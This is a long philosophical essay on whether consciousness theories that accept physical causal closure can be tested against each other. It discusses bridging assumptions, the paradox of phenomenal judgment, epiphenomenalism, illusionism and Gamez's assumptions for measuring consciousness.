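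This example shows how the theorem can be correct while experiments still provide evidence. The theorem concerns what each theory predicts given N, but an experimenter does not yet know N. If she trusts reports, she expects a brain in which visual activity alone can move the finger if A is true, but not if B is true. Recordings showing that visual activity alone cannot move the finger in human brains therefore count against A, even though supporters of A never claimed that experience interferes with physics. Physical data can thus favour one closure-obeying theory over another, provided that the experimenter has independent grounds for trusting reports.

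Kleiner and Hartmann leave bridging assumptions out of the proof, which is reasonable once we know the physical facts. At that point, A conflicts with the assumption that people report what they experience, and we cannot determine from the data which of the two to give up. This leaves open what could justify the assumption.

Chalmers (1998) argues in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* that ordinary experiments cannot establish the principles scientists use to judge what a subject is conscious of. If scientists had a "consciousness meter", they could compare its readings with what people say. Without one, they rely on what he calls pre-experimental bridging principles. The most common is that if someone says she sees a table, she is conscious of a table. Scientists who work with monkeys need a wider principle, because monkeys cannot talk. Chalmers suggests treating information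 as conscious when it is directly available for controlling many kinds of response, which he calls global availability. Such principles rest partly on judgements about what counts as a conscious process and partly on what people notice in their own experience.

Chalmers then reconstructs the search for neural correlates as an argument with three steps. Consciousness goes with global availability, which is the bridging principle. Global availability goes with some neural process, which is what experiments find. Therefore consciousness goes with that neural process. He concludes that any neural correlate found in this way will be a mechanism of global availability. This is a problem for experiments meant to compare theories, because the bridging principle is very close to GNWT, and a researcher who starts from it has largely accepted that theory before collecting any data. The figures of 0.95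 and 0.05 similarly counted against A, because they allowed for very few faces that the participant saw and did not report, while A implies that there were 40.

Evidence from one's own case has the same limitation. Most people find that they can describe their experiences when asked, which is a good reason to trust reports in general. But a person can compare an experience with her report only if she noticed the experience, and then she could probably have reported it. She can't use the comparison to learn about a brief experience that never reached the systems that control her speech and hands.

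McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, considers a more hopeful method, modelled on the history of the thermometer. At first, people could judge temperature only by touch. They noticed that things that felt hotter also made fluids expand more, and the best explanation was that temperature caused both the feeling and the expansion. They built instruments on that basis, used them on things too hot to touch, and eventually trusted them over touch. Similarly, researchers could begin with clear cases of conscious perception and look for abilities that accompany them, such as overriding a primed response or quickly noticing that a learned pattern no longer holds. If these abilities reliably occur with reported experience, researchers could use them to look for experience in fish, or to correct a report. For example, people who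 report mental images usually show certain effects, including changes in pupil size and stronger fear when reading a scary story. If someone claimed vivid imagery but showed none of these effects, the best explanation might be that the report was wrong.

With this method, researchers would take reports less on faith, because they could revise how much they trust them. But McKilliam doubts that they would all reach the same conclusion. Temperature was a single phenomenon, so people who started from slightly different guesses ended up agreeing. Consciousness research involves several real phenomena that are close together, including global availability, self-monitoring and perceptual processing. He compares this to Newton's method, a procedure for finding where a curve crosses the horizontal axis by improving on an initial guess. If the curve crosses the axis twice, the answer depends on the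 initial guess. Researchers who start by trusting reports may end up with global availability, while those who start by trusting correct guesses about a stimulus may end up with perceptual processing. In the 100-trial experiment, the first group would arrive at something like B and the second at something like A.

### Temperature, water and life

Someone could also object that the proof would rule out too much. Chemistry, biology and psychology all describe things made of the same particles. If rival theories cannot be tested against each other when they agree about the particles, that should be true in these sciences too. A person could accept every fact about the molecules in a glass, and every instrument reading, while denying that water is H₂O. She would predict the same data as any chemist, yet nobody concludes that experiments cannot show what water is.

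*Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) makes a related point about two rooms that current physics describes in the same way. The special sciences supervene on physics if there can be no difference in what they describe without a physical difference. The paper argues that, if they do, psychologists using their accepted methods could not find that the statement "the lady has the qualia red" fits what happens in one room but not in the other. This argument does not use causal closure. It compares two situations instead of two theories, but it suggests that consciousness is not the only subject in which the physical facts fix the data.

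An example from *Sensations and Brain Processes* (Smart 1959), a founding paper of the identity theory, makes the objection more pressing. Smart considers whether sensations could be processes in the heart, the liver or the kidneys. He calls this a purely empirical issue and the verdict "overwhelmingly in favor of the brain", because those organs are not complex enough and the right sorts of things do not go on in them. But a modern defender of the heart could accept all of physiology, including the brain's role in producing speech. His theory would change nothing in the physical account, so by the theorem no experiment could distinguish it from GNWT. If that is a good reason to call the choice between GNWT and IIT unscientific, it is an equally good reason to say that science has never shown that we feel with our brains.

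Kleiner and Hartmann, who exempt temperature and life from their result, defend the exemption for temperature in a footnote. Thermodynamics deals with large-scale quantities, and physicists can test it without mentioning molecules. Molecules come in only when they reduce thermodynamics to statistical mechanics, and there the temperature helps to determine what the molecules are probably doing. The probability that a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T is in a particular state of energy E is

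p = e^(−E/kT) / Z

Here k is a constant of nature, and the partition function Z, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is the sum of e^(−E/kT) over all the system's states. Suppose a system has only two states, separated by an energy gap ΔE, with 37 particles in the upper state for every 100 in the lower one. Since e⁻¹ is about 0.37, ΔE/kT must be about 1, so the temperature is about ΔE/k. Anyone who accepts the energies and the numbers of particles has to accept this temperature. But supporters of GNWT and IIT can agree on every neuron's firing rate and still disagree about what the person experiences.

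The reply is correct about temperature as physicists understand it, but it depends on the assumption that "temperature" refers to the T in that formula. Someone could accept all the particle numbers but claim that temperature is really the total energy of motion of an object's molecules. A bath at 40 °C has far more of this energy than a cup of tea at 80 °C, so he would have to say that the bath is hotter. He would still predict the same thermometer readings as everyone else, and he would still expect the tea to burn his tongue. His theory shares the accepted physical account, so the theorem's reasoning applies to it. We reject it because temperature is what thermometers measure and what determines which way heat flows when two objects touch. This part of the word's meaning therefore serves as a bridging assumption.

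An identity theorist can say the same about "pain". We first pick out pain as the state that people typically have when something injures them and that makes them wince and try to get away. Physiologists then look for whatever has those causes and effects. Smart's own account is slightly different. He suggests that a person who reports a yellowish-orange after-image means something like "There is something going on which is like what is going on when" she really sees an orange in good light. This description is *topic-neutral*, meaning that it leaves open whether the thing going on is physical. Polger's *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* illustrates this with the remark "someone telephoned", which may be about a doctor although it contains nothing medical. Scientists can then discover that the thing going on is a brain process, as they discovered that lightning is an electrical discharge.

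Functionalists and identity theorists can resist the conclusion that their theories have no basis in observation. They can add to the shared physical account a claim that words like "pain" refer to whatever fits a certain description, and experiments can then find out what fits it. This answers someone who says that consciousness is in the heart, because experiments on hearts and brains can show that nothing in the heart responds to oranges and injuries in the right way.

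It is less clear that the answer helps to decide between A and B. On the 40 trials without a press, the face caused activity in the visual cortex, as it does when the participant plainly sees a face, but this activity did not lead to a report. It therefore had some of the usual causes and effects of seeing a face but lacked others. If we use Smart's description instead, we have to ask whether what went on was like what goes on when the participant really sees a face. It was alike in the visual cortex but not in the frontal cortex. Smart admitted that his account works only if people can report that two things are alike without being able to say how, and he was not sure that they can. If we don't specify how the two must be alike, his description fits both theories.

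Biologists face a similar choice with viruses. They agree that viruses copy themselves inside cells and have no metabolism of their own. Whether to call viruses alive depends on which features of life one considers essential, and few biologists would expect an experiment to decide it. One could likewise say that there was visual activity without frontal activity in the 40 trials, and that it is up to us whether to call that an experience.

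Most people will find this harder to accept for experience than for life. If an anaesthetic paralyses a patient without putting her fully to sleep, it seems to matter a great deal whether she felt the surgeon's knife, and deciding how to use the word "feel" would not settle whether she did. Chalmers holds that even a full explanation of how information becomes available for report and control would leave open why experience accompanies it. Nobody asks a similar question about temperature after learning what thermometers and molecules do. How well the comparison works therefore depends largely on whether one already thinks that an experience is nothing more than its causes and effects. On that view, the proof threatens research on consciousness no more than research on heat. Otherwise, the proof applies to whatever else one thinks experience involves.

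### Choosing between theories that predict the same data

Scientists sometimes choose between theories that no experiment can separate. Smart wrote that "there is no conceivable experiment which could decide between" materialism, in the form of the identity theory, and epiphenomenalism. This anticipates part of Kleiner and Hartmann's theorem by more than sixty years. But he did not conclude that the choice was arbitrary. He compared epiphenomenalism to the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God created the earth around 4000 BC, complete with eroded cliffs and fossils in the right layers of rock. No evidence could count against Gosse's theory, but no geologist takes it seriously, because it requires us to accept without explanation millions of facts that evolution and erosion would explain.

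Epiphenomenalists face a similar objection because they need special laws connecting arrangements of perhaps billions of neurons with sensations that have no effect on those neurons. Such laws would be unlike any others known to science, which relate simple constituents to one another. The identity theory does not need them, so Smart preferred it for its simplicity. Polger reports that many philosophers still agree with Smart that theories about the nature of the mind do not compete as scientific hypotheses do, and that simplicity is a good reason to prefer one over another.

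Simplicity is a good argument against a theory that adds an ingredient, but A and B contain the same ingredients and differ only about which brain activity goes with experience. A's rule is slightly shorter because it mentions only the visual cortex, but that is a poor reason to believe that the participant had 40 experiences she never reported. Those experiences seem like an untidy addition only if we already expect reports to match experience.

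Explanatory power looks more promising. According to Albantakis, a good explanation of consciousness accounts for many facts in a unified and precise way, is consistent with itself and with the rest of our knowledge, is simpler than the alternatives, and makes testable predictions. Her example in favour of IIT is the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex but does not contribute to experience. IIT explains this by the cerebellum's poor integration, since it is wired in separate modules through which signals mostly run in one direction. A theory that explains this fact seems to deserve some credit, even if its rivals predict the same brain recordings.

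However, the fact that IIT explains here is about experience, and no brain recording contains it. Researchers infer it largely from people with damage to the cerebellum, who may move clumsily but still describe what they see and feel. Kirkeby-Hinrup, in *Quantifying empirical support for theories of consciousness*, observes that current theories largely agree about information processing and behaviour and differ about what it is like to be conscious. He proposes quantifying the evidence offered for each theory and then using an approach inspired by Bayesian reasoning to infer which theory explains it best. But to compare how well theories explain experience, we need facts about who experienced what, and we get those through bridging assumptions. If supporters of A and B disagree about whether 40 experiences occurred, they disagree about what the theories have to explain.

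Interpretations of quantum mechanics are a well-known comparison. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. On the pilot-wave interpretation, only one outcome occurs, and a wave guides particles that always have definite positions. The two give the same predictions for ordinary quantum experiments, but physicists and philosophers still argue for one or the other on grounds of simplicity and fit with relativity. Few would call either interpretation unscientific merely because the other predicts the same results. Some theories on which the wave function physically collapses, however, make different predictions that experimenters can test. In this respect they resemble theory C, on which experience adds ten button presses.

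The comparison with the two quantum interpretations supports a milder description of closure-obeying theories than Kleiner and Hartmann give, because scientists may still have reason to prefer one of two theories that experiments cannot tell apart. But supporters of the two interpretations agree about the results that need explaining, such as where a particle hit a screen, and disagree about what underlies them. Consciousness researchers often disagree about whether the experience they are trying to explain occurred at all, so they have less common ground for comparing explanations.

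For a related reason, McKilliam doubts that testing theories will lead researchers to agree. Each of the main theories describes something real in the brain, such as global availability, the monitoring of one's own mental states or the integration of information. Research on each can therefore keep producing good results whether or not what it describes has anything to do with experience. To decide between the theories, an experiment would have to examine a case in which researchers are unsure whether experience is present. Each researcher could then reasonably rely on the theory she already finds most convincing, so the experiment may increase their disagreement. Even if the next generation agreed on one theory, this might only be because they had attended the same conferences and received the same training.

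McKilliam's problem would arise even without closure, because nobody has a consciousness meter. He is fairly optimistic that researchers can make progress if they face the problem openly. Kleiner had argued in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) that closure causes a more basic difficulty. A science of consciousness requires that scientists can communicate about experience at least to some extent, and closure, as an assumption about what physical causes can do, also applies to speech, writing and every other means of communication. If physical causes are sufficient for everything people say about their experiences, we need an explanation of how what they say could be evidence that the experiences occurred.

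## Whether reports can be evidence of experience in a closed physical world

When someone says "I am in pain", most people assume she says it because she is in pain. If nerve signals are enough to produce the words, it is unclear what role the pain played in producing them. Philosophers raised this problem long before Kleiner and Hartmann's proof, usually as an objection to theories on which experience is nonphysical. Their arguments also bear on whether an experimenter can learn anything from a button press about what a participant saw.

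### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, gave the problem its best-known form. He is concerned with judgments such as "I'm having a red sensation now". He defines a judgment by its role in thought and speech, so a complete physical description of a person settles which judgments she makes. He then sets out four claims:

1. The physical domain is causally closed.
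2. The physical facts logically settle what people judge and say about consciousness.
3. The physical facts do not logically settle whether anyone is conscious.
4. We know that we are conscious.

The first two claims imply that everything anyone has ever said about experience has a physical explanation. If the third is also true, that explanation neither mentions experience nor implies that there is any. The fourth then looks doubtful, because when people know something, the fact they know usually helps to explain why they believe it. For example, people believe in stars partly because there are stars. By contrast, we can arguably explain why people believe in UFOs without supposing that there are any, and this makes the belief less credible.

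Chalmers illustrates the problem by imagining a zombie twin, a being physically identical to him that has no experiences. The twin writes the same chapters on the mysteries of consciousness and professes the same love of deep greens and purples. Whatever explains the twin's sentences also explains Chalmers's, since the same things happen in both brains. Chalmers thinks the description of a zombie contains no contradiction, though he does not think zombies exist. Anyone who thinks the description is contradictory will reject the third claim.

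Physiologists could in principle explain an action neuron by neuron without using the word "memory", and nobody concludes that memory is irrelevant to what people do. One might argue that experience is likewise relevant even if a physical explanation doesn't mention it. Chalmers answers with the example of a bachelor. If we explain a man's wish for female company by saying that he is male and unmarried, his being a bachelor is still relevant, because it is the same fact in other words. An explanation in terms of neurons likewise describes memory in more detail, but if the third claim is true, it does not describe experience.

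Chalmers suggests that we should expect any reflective system with a sensible design to talk about experience, even if experience plays no part in what it says. Suppose engineers build a machine that perceives its surroundings and can reason about its own perceptions. If we ask how it knows that a red tricycle is in front of it, it will probably reply that it just sees the tricycle, and that the tricycle looks red. It probably won't list the sensors that fired, because it doesn't need access to those details. It might also wonder why red looks the way it does. We could explain all of this from its design without knowing whether it had any experiences. In Chalmers's words, "consciousness is surprising, but claims about consciousness are not". If he is right, a listener who knew enough about how brains work would learn nothing more about experience from hearing people discuss it.

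### Epiphenomenalism and the common cause

Epiphenomenalists are the most exposed to this problem, because they accept that pain has no part in producing the words "I am in pain". In *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, Strøm-Hansen (2021) follows the philosopher William Robinson in setting out the usual objection to their view. On this objection, a report of an experience can express knowledge only if the experience helped to cause it. According to epiphenomenalism, no experience helps to cause any report, so if the view is true, no report of an experience expresses knowledge.

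This would undermine the case for epiphenomenalism itself. Its supporters base their belief that brain events cause pain partly on people's reports of pain. Many also rely on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like, which suggests that some facts are not physical. But if people cannot know about their own experiences, Mary cannot know that she has learned anything.

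Robinson, who defends epiphenomenalism, rejects the first premise. He thinks that a single brain state causes both the pain and, by a separate route, the report. The report would then be evidence of the pain even though the pain did not cause it, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm even though the storm does not make it fall.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this account with the interactionist's, in which the brain state causes the pain and the pain causes the later brain events that produce the words. Those later events don't show which account is correct. On both accounts, the speaker would not have said she was in pain unless she had just been in pain. If this is what makes her report informative, epiphenomenalists can trust it as much as anyone else.

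Dwayne Moore objects that two effects of one cause may be irrelevant to each other. He imagines a twig that hits a rock in a stream and knocks off two grains of sand, which float down different branches. Where one grain ends up is irrelevant to where the other does. Strøm-Hansen replies that the grains separate by chance, whereas epiphenomenalists believe that laws of nature connect each kind of brain state with a kind of experience. Given such a law, the report is a reliable sign of the pain.

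The reply therefore depends on these laws, and Moore asks how anyone could know that they hold, since the brain state that produces the words "I am in pain" might have produced an itch instead of pain, or no experience at all. Strøm-Hansen thinks Moore is demanding too much, because gravity might also have followed a different law, yet astronomers still know how the planets move.

The comparison with gravity is limited because nobody has observed another person's pain except through reports and other physical signs, so nobody has checked the signs against the pain. Astronomers could compare rival laws by observing where the planets went, and sailors learned to trust barometers because they could also see storms. In the 100-trial experiment, the common-cause reply works equally well with either theory. If A is true, visual activity causes an experience of the face and, on 60 trials, also leads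 to a press. If B is true, the frontal activity that leads to the press is also needed for the experience. Either way, the participant would not have pressed without seeing the face. Strøm-Hansen points out that people can have experiences without reporting them, which is what A implies about the other 40 trials. The common-cause reply explains how reports could be evidence once we accept a law, but it gives us no reason to accept one law over the other.

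Epiphenomenalists can partly explain why the kind of experience should match the word. A child learns the word "red" by hearing adults use it near tomatoes and fire engines. These objects cause a certain type of brain event in her, which her brain comes to connect with the word. The same events also cause her sensation, so she will use "red" for whatever sensation tomatoes normally give her. This explains why her reports are consistent, but they would be just as consistent if tomatoes gave her the sensation that grass gives other people.

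In the nineteenth century, William James raised a harder question about matching, which is why people mostly enjoy what is good for them and dislike what harms them. If feelings have no effects, natural selection cannot have produced this match, because an animal that felt agony whenever it ate would behave like any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers epiphenomenalists the answer that selection can favour a reward system in the brain that makes animals repeat useful behaviour, and that "pleasure" refers to whatever that system produces in consciousness. But this makes the match true by definition. If the reward system had produced the feeling we now call agony, "pleasure" would have referred to that feeling. The answer therefore doesn't explain why the system doesn't produce agony, which was James's question.

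### Pauen's argument about psychophysical laws

Michael Pauen raised the question of laws in the two papers that anticipated Kleiner and Hartmann's proof. *Painless pain* (2000) criticizes property dualism, the view that experiences are nonphysical properties of physical beings, and *Feeling causes* (2006) criticizes epiphenomenalism.

Epiphenomenalists admit that an experience could logically vary while everything physical stayed the same, but they hold that the laws of nature prevent it. In the abstract of the second paper, which appears on his PhilPeople page, Michael Pauen replies that such a variation would have no effects, so nobody could detect it, not even the person whose experience varied. Nobody can therefore establish the laws that are supposed to rule out such variations, and for all anyone knows, the variations happen constantly.

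If epiphenomenalism is true, a person can't use her memory or notes to find out whether a brain state always comes with pain. Suppose a patient is scanned on Monday and again on Tuesday. Both times the scanner shows the same brain state and she says that she is in pain. On Tuesday she can attend to her current pain, but for Monday she must rely on her memory and notes. According to epiphenomenalism, Monday's brain state, not her pain, produced both, so she would have the same memory and notes if that brain state had come with an itch or with no experience at all.

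The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a reply by Alexander Staudacher, who compares Pauen's challenge to the demand that we prove we are not brains in vats. Nobody can meet that demand, yet we know that there are tables, and physicists do physics without waiting for an answer. Staudacher adds that one can raise similar doubts about interactionism. The encyclopedia extends the point to physicalism with an intentionally silly example in which pain is identical with a combination of a brain state and a phase of the Moon, while memories depend on the brain state alone. People would then sometimes say and remember that they were in pain when they were not, and no evidence would reveal the mistake.

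Staudacher has a good answer to someone who doubts that any laws connect brains with experience. Scientists may reasonably ignore the possibility that no such laws exist, as they ignore the possibility that we are brains in vats. But they cannot ignore the choice between A and B in the same way, because consciousness researchers seriously defend theories of both kinds. Pauen's argument is therefore most damaging when it concerns which law holds, and physicalists face a version of it on that question too.

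### The exclusion argument and the physicalist way out

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument uses closure against a wider group of philosophers, many of whom consider themselves physicalists. They hold that different neural states can give rise to the same mental state in different people, so the mental state is not identical with any one of those neural states. Kim argues that such a mental state would have nothing left to cause. For example, the firing of certain neurons is enough to make a woman cry out. If her pain is something other than that firing, and her behaviour does not systematically have two sufficient causes, then the pain does not cause her cry.

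One functionalist answer, from Sydney Shoemaker, is that a mental state has some of the causal powers of the neural state that realises it, namely those that every realiser of that mental state shares. Critics object that this assumes mental states have causal powers, which Kim had questioned. Kim thought that functional definitions suit beliefs and desires better than the qualities of pains, itches and smells.

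An identity theorist avoids the problem, because if the pain is the firing of the neurons, the two don't compete as causes. Many physicalists, including David Papineau, also use closure to argue for this identity. *Is the Mystery an Illusion?* calls this the "causal argument" and notes that it starts from the natural assumption that experiences often have physical effects.

The identity theory avoids the objection that defeats, or at least weakens, epiphenomenalism. On this theory, pain causes people to say that they are in pain, just as fire causes smoke, and we can infer the cause from the effect. Chalmers thinks that some of the paradox remains, because explaining the words in terms of neurons still doesn't imply that anyone feels anything, unless we could work out the identity from the physical facts alone. But for reports to serve as evidence, it would be enough that the experience is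 among their causes.

That still does not settle which physical state the experience is. Suppose A and B are both identity theories. According to A, the experience of the face is the visual activity, which occurs on all 100 trials and leads to a press on 60 of them. According to B, it is the visual and frontal activity together, which occurs only on those 60 trials and leads to a press every time. So on either theory, an experience of the face caused all 60 presses.

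The experimenter's bridging assumption is that the participant presses only if she saw the face, and that she presses whenever she saw it. Both identity theories include the first part but differ on the second. The claim that experience causes reports does not establish the second part, because a cause can fail to have its usual effect. A fire in a sealed room, for example, may produce no smoke that anyone outside can see. The identity theory thus gives us good reason to believe a person who says she saw something, but much less reason to infer from a person's silence that she saw nothing.

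### Illusionism

Others respond to the paradox by giving up the claim that we know we are conscious, at least in the sense that creates the difficulty. If we can explain why people judge that they have experiences without supposing that they have any, perhaps there is nothing else to explain. Similarly, atheists explain belief in gods by pointing to insecurity, the need for shared ritual and arguments that looked convincing before Darwin, and they take the success of such explanations as further evidence that there are no gods.

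Chalmers calls this the most powerful argument for a reductive or eliminative view of consciousness. He quotes Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1979 that introspection reveals our judgments and, beyond them, only "darkness". Chalmers replies that people posited gods to explain other things, such as the apparent design of living creatures, so a better explanation of those things removes the reason to posit gods. But nobody posited pain to explain behaviour, and he thinks pain is itself one of the things we have to explain. He also thinks his own introspection reveals sensations as well as judgments.

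This disagreement is hard to resolve by argument, but its consequences for experiments are fairly clear. If illusionists are right, reports are evidence about the judgments that produce them, and scientists can study how the brain forms those judgments. Two illusionists who disagree about the mechanism disagree about something physical, so an experiment can show which of them is wrong. Once they agree on all the physical facts, they have nothing left to disagree about, so Kleiner and Hartmann's theorem is not much of a problem for illusionism.

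Illusionists can't tell us whether the participant had 40 unreported experiences of the kind A describes, because they don't think anyone has such experiences. They can ask only whether her brain formed a judgment that she saw a face on those trials, and what else it did with the image. Those questions are enough if illusionists are right about experience. But someone who thinks it mattered whether a silent patient felt the surgeon's knife wants to know about the experience itself, which those questions leave out.

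### Direct acquaintance

Chalmers accepts all four claims in the paradox and tries to reconcile them by arguing that knowledge of one's own experience does not depend on causation. If a belief is justified only by a causal chain, the chain could be missing without the believer noticing. A brain in a vat would believe in tables just as firmly as we do. But everything could not seem the same to me if I had no experience, because things seeming a certain way is already an experience. Chalmers concludes that the pain itself justifies my belief that I am in pain. He calls this relation acquaintance. His zombie twin forms the same judgments by the same brain processes but has no pain to justify them.

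Robert Kirk doubts that anyone could be acquainted with an experience that has no effects. He imagines that the brain also gives off tiny electrical currents that mirror its activity and affect nothing. We would never notice or think about these currents, so he sees no reason why we should be any better acquainted with experiences that are equally inert. Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, answers that experiences are part of the person who has them, whereas the currents are merely something her brain produces. On this view, an experience can also be part of a thought. Someone who has forgotten a song's name can think about the song by running the tune through her head, and someone with an itch can think about itching by using the itch itself. The answer depends on a dualist view of persons, as Yetter-Chappell intends, so it will not persuade anyone who believes that a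 person is a physical organism. But it does show that a dualist need not treat experience as something outside the person trying to know about it.

If people are directly acquainted with their experiences, a participant may know with certainty that she sees a face. But other scientists get only her words, as Kleiner and Hartmann noted about introspection. Chalmers concedes this when he says that he and his zombie twin are identical from the outside. Consciousness researchers still disagree about how much this matters. *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'* (2021) says that the "hottest debate" was about whether first-person data contain information that is not available in third-person reports.

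Acquaintance with their own experience may still let people reject some theories privately. A theory might accept all of physiology but deny that human brains ever produce experience. It would predict the same recordings and conversations as any rival that accepts physical closure. If Chalmers is right, anyone who has experienced the taste of coffee has conclusive evidence against it, even though no data file could contain that evidence. Each reader of a scientific paper could check the theory against her own case without trusting anyone's report.

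This method does not work for A and B, because people cannot check their own case for experiences they never noticed. Acquaintance does not change that. Chalmers distinguishes having an experience from believing one has it, and he thinks we have many experiences about which we form no beliefs. The 40 unreported experiences that A implies could be of this kind.

### Causation as making a difference

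Kim's argument is most convincing if we think of causation as a kind of push that the physical event supplies in full. Many philosophers instead say that one thing causes another if changing the first, while holding other relevant factors fixed, would change the second. On this account, a mental state and a physical state might both cause what someone says, without either excluding the other as a cause.

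The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how L. A. Shapiro and E. Sober apply this idea. Mice with long tails have offspring with long tails. To test whether the parents' tails are the cause, an experimenter can cut them off and leave the parents' genes unchanged. The offspring's tails are as long as before, so the genes must be responsible. Testing pain in the same way would require removing the pain while keeping the brain state. If the pain is the brain state, or if the brain state realises it, nobody could do this even in principle. Shapiro and Sober conclude that it makes no sense to demand that the pain contribute something extra. M. Baumgartner objects that this impossibility also counts against calling the pain a cause, because such an account requires that we be able to change one factor while holding the others fixed.

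Even if Shapiro and Sober are right, their argument only removes an objection to mental causes. But the difference-making account helps exclude some theories about which physical state an experience is. A physicalist who thinks that experiences cause reports has no reason to count the Moon as part of the physical state that is pain, because changing the Moon's phase makes no difference to what anyone says about pain. She can't dismiss A or B in this way, because the presses stop if an experimenter suppresses either the participant's visual activity or her frontal activity.

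Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025, revised 2026), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, raise a more basic objection to arguments from closure. Physical theories describe how a system's states evolve, but they do not specify which states are causes and which are effects. That distinction appears only in a causal model, where each relation has a direction. They therefore deny that causal closure follows from physics alone, since deriving it also requires assuming that physical determination is all there is to causation. They propose keeping both a physical description of a system, in which physical states alone determine later physical states, and a causal description of the same system, in which mental states can be among the causes of physical changes.

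This gives scientists a way to call experience a cause without adding any force to physics. However, the argument about data can be made without the word "cause". Montero and Papineau had already defined closure in terms of determination, and Kleiner and Hartmann's proof requires only that physical events determine what is on the disk. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi accept this kind of determination, because they require every causal model to be translatable into a physical description in which physical states determine what happens next. They also note that different internal organisations can produce the same sequence of physical states.

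Supporters of A and B could each build a causal model in which experience causes the button presses. If the two models have the same physical translation, including what would happen under any experimental interference with the brain, the disk will hold 60 presses whichever model is correct. If the models imply different results after some interference, their physical translations also differ, and an experimenter can interfere in that way and count the presses.

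## Experiments that rely on reports, and experiments that remove them

If closure holds, an experimenter who treats button presses as measurements of experience needs to explain how the presses can measure anything besides their physical causes. In *The measurement of consciousness*, Gamez (2014) bases an explanation on assumptions that physicalists, dualists and epiphenomenalists can all accept. Researchers can then look for the physical correlates of consciousness without first settling the metaphysics, but their results hold only under those assumptions.

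### Gamez's six assumptions

By a correlate of an experience, Gamez means the smallest set of physical structures that is present whenever the experience is present and absent whenever it is absent. It could be activity in one brain area, synchronised firing across several areas, or something less obvious, such as electromagnetic waves. In plain words, he assumes the following (the "A" stands for "assumption" and has nothing to do with theory A):

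- A1: The normally functioning adult human brain is conscious at least some of the time.
- A2: Under the actual laws of nature, physically identical brains have identical experiences.
- A3: During an experiment, what people report varies with what they experience.
- A4: During an experiment, every experience a person has is available for report, whether or not she reports it.
- A5: The physical world is causally closed.
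- A6: The correlates of consciousness cause the reports.

A1 sets aside the possibility that other people are zombies. A2 sets aside colour inversion, in which two people in the same brain state both say "blue" while one experiences red and the other green. A3 requires only some statistical dependence between reports and experiences. Gamez expects the match to be rough, because experience changes several times a second and describing it aloud takes seconds.

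A4 is much more demanding. If people could have experiences that never reach the systems for memory and report, any trial that the experimenter records as "not seen" might contain one. Gamez writes that "ghostly ecosystems of unreportable consciousnesses" would undermine every comparison between seen and unseen trials. But he restricts A4 to experiments, and thinks it likely that inaccessible experience exists outside them. This restriction is hard to justify, because participants have the same brains inside and outside the laboratory. Gamez argues that research of this kind could not proceed without A4, which gives researchers a reason to adopt the assumption without showing that it is true.

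Gamez compares his list of assumptions to Chalmers's pre-experimental bridging principles. Like those principles, most of the assumptions are untestable, because the experiments depend on them. But Gamez assumes less than Chalmers, who treats information as conscious if and only if it is globally available. Gamez assumes only that conscious information is available for report, which leaves open what kind of processing accompanies consciousness.

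### Which correlates can cause reports

Gamez states A5 precisely by using the philosopher Phil Dowe's account of causation, in which two objects interact causally when their paths cross and they exchange a conserved quantity. Physicists hold that energy, momentum and electric charge are conserved, so if one thing gains energy, something else must have supplied it. In Gamez's example, a car hits a tree at 5 metres per second and knocks it over by passing momentum to it. The hot engine arrives at the same speed and moment, but too little of its heat reaches the tree to make any difference, so the engine's temperature does not cause the fall.

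On this account, a nonphysical experience could start a report only by giving a nerve cell some energy or charge, and A5 rules that out. A6 avoids the problem because it holds that the correlate starts the report. The experience accompanies the correlate, which acts on other nerve cells, and eventually the person speaks. An identity theorist can accept this because she thinks the experience *is* the correlate. An epiphenomenalist can accept it too, since it closely resembles Robinson's common-cause account of reports.

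Gamez then divides proposed correlates by whether they could cause a report. A global workspace made of firing neurons could, because neurons pass charge to one another. A pattern in a functional MRI (fMRI) scan could not, because the scanner detects changes in blood flow that peak several seconds after the neurons have fired, often after the person has answered. Such a pattern might predict experience very accurately, but Gamez argues that it can't be the experience, because reports would then have no connection with what they describe. He has similar doubts about integrated information, because the amount of integration within an area can vary independently of the area's effects on the rest of the brain. Supporters of IIT could answer that the neurons whose activity is integrated do cause reports.

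The conserved-quantity account also fits the brain less well than it fits cars and trees. A nerve cell can trigger a response when it stops firing and so stops inhibiting another cell. The first cell seems to be a cause of the response, although it passes nothing to the second at that moment. Gamez allows for such problems by saying that a better physical account of causation could replace Dowe's.

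Unlike most of the list, A6 can be tested to some extent. Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s suggested that the brain begins to prepare a movement before the person is aware of deciding to move. If every plausible correlate of an experience likewise appeared only after the brain had begun preparing the report, the correlates could not be causing the reports. Gamez says researchers should then reject his framework.

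### When reports leave out detail

In *The measurement of consciousness*, a comment on Gamez's paper with the same main title, Rosseinsky (2015) argues that A4 prevents researchers from settling some of the field's central disputes. He describes an early visual area that represents a scene in fine detail and passes a coarser version to a later area. Only the later area sends visual information to the systems that control speech and movement.

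Suppose a photograph of a lawn flashes up. The early area registers individual blades of grass, while the later area registers only a rough green surface, which is what the participant reports seeing. On one theory, experience corresponds to activity in the early area, so she experienced the separate blades but could not say so. On another, it corresponds to activity in the later area, so her report was complete. Supporters of both theories accept the same activity in both areas and the same words. If a scientist could read the position of every blade from the early area, both sides would accept that too.

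This case is harder than the 100-trial experiment, in which theories A and B disagreed about trials without a press. Here the participant reports an experience every time, and what she reports is true on either theory. Trusting people when they say they saw something therefore does not help decide between the theories.

A4 does decide between them, but only by excluding the early-area theory before any data are collected. On that theory, she experienced the blades of grass but could not have reported them however she was questioned, which contradicts A4. A researcher who adopted A4 and collected the data would conclude that experience goes with the later area, and Rosseinsky calls the resulting confidence "false certainty".

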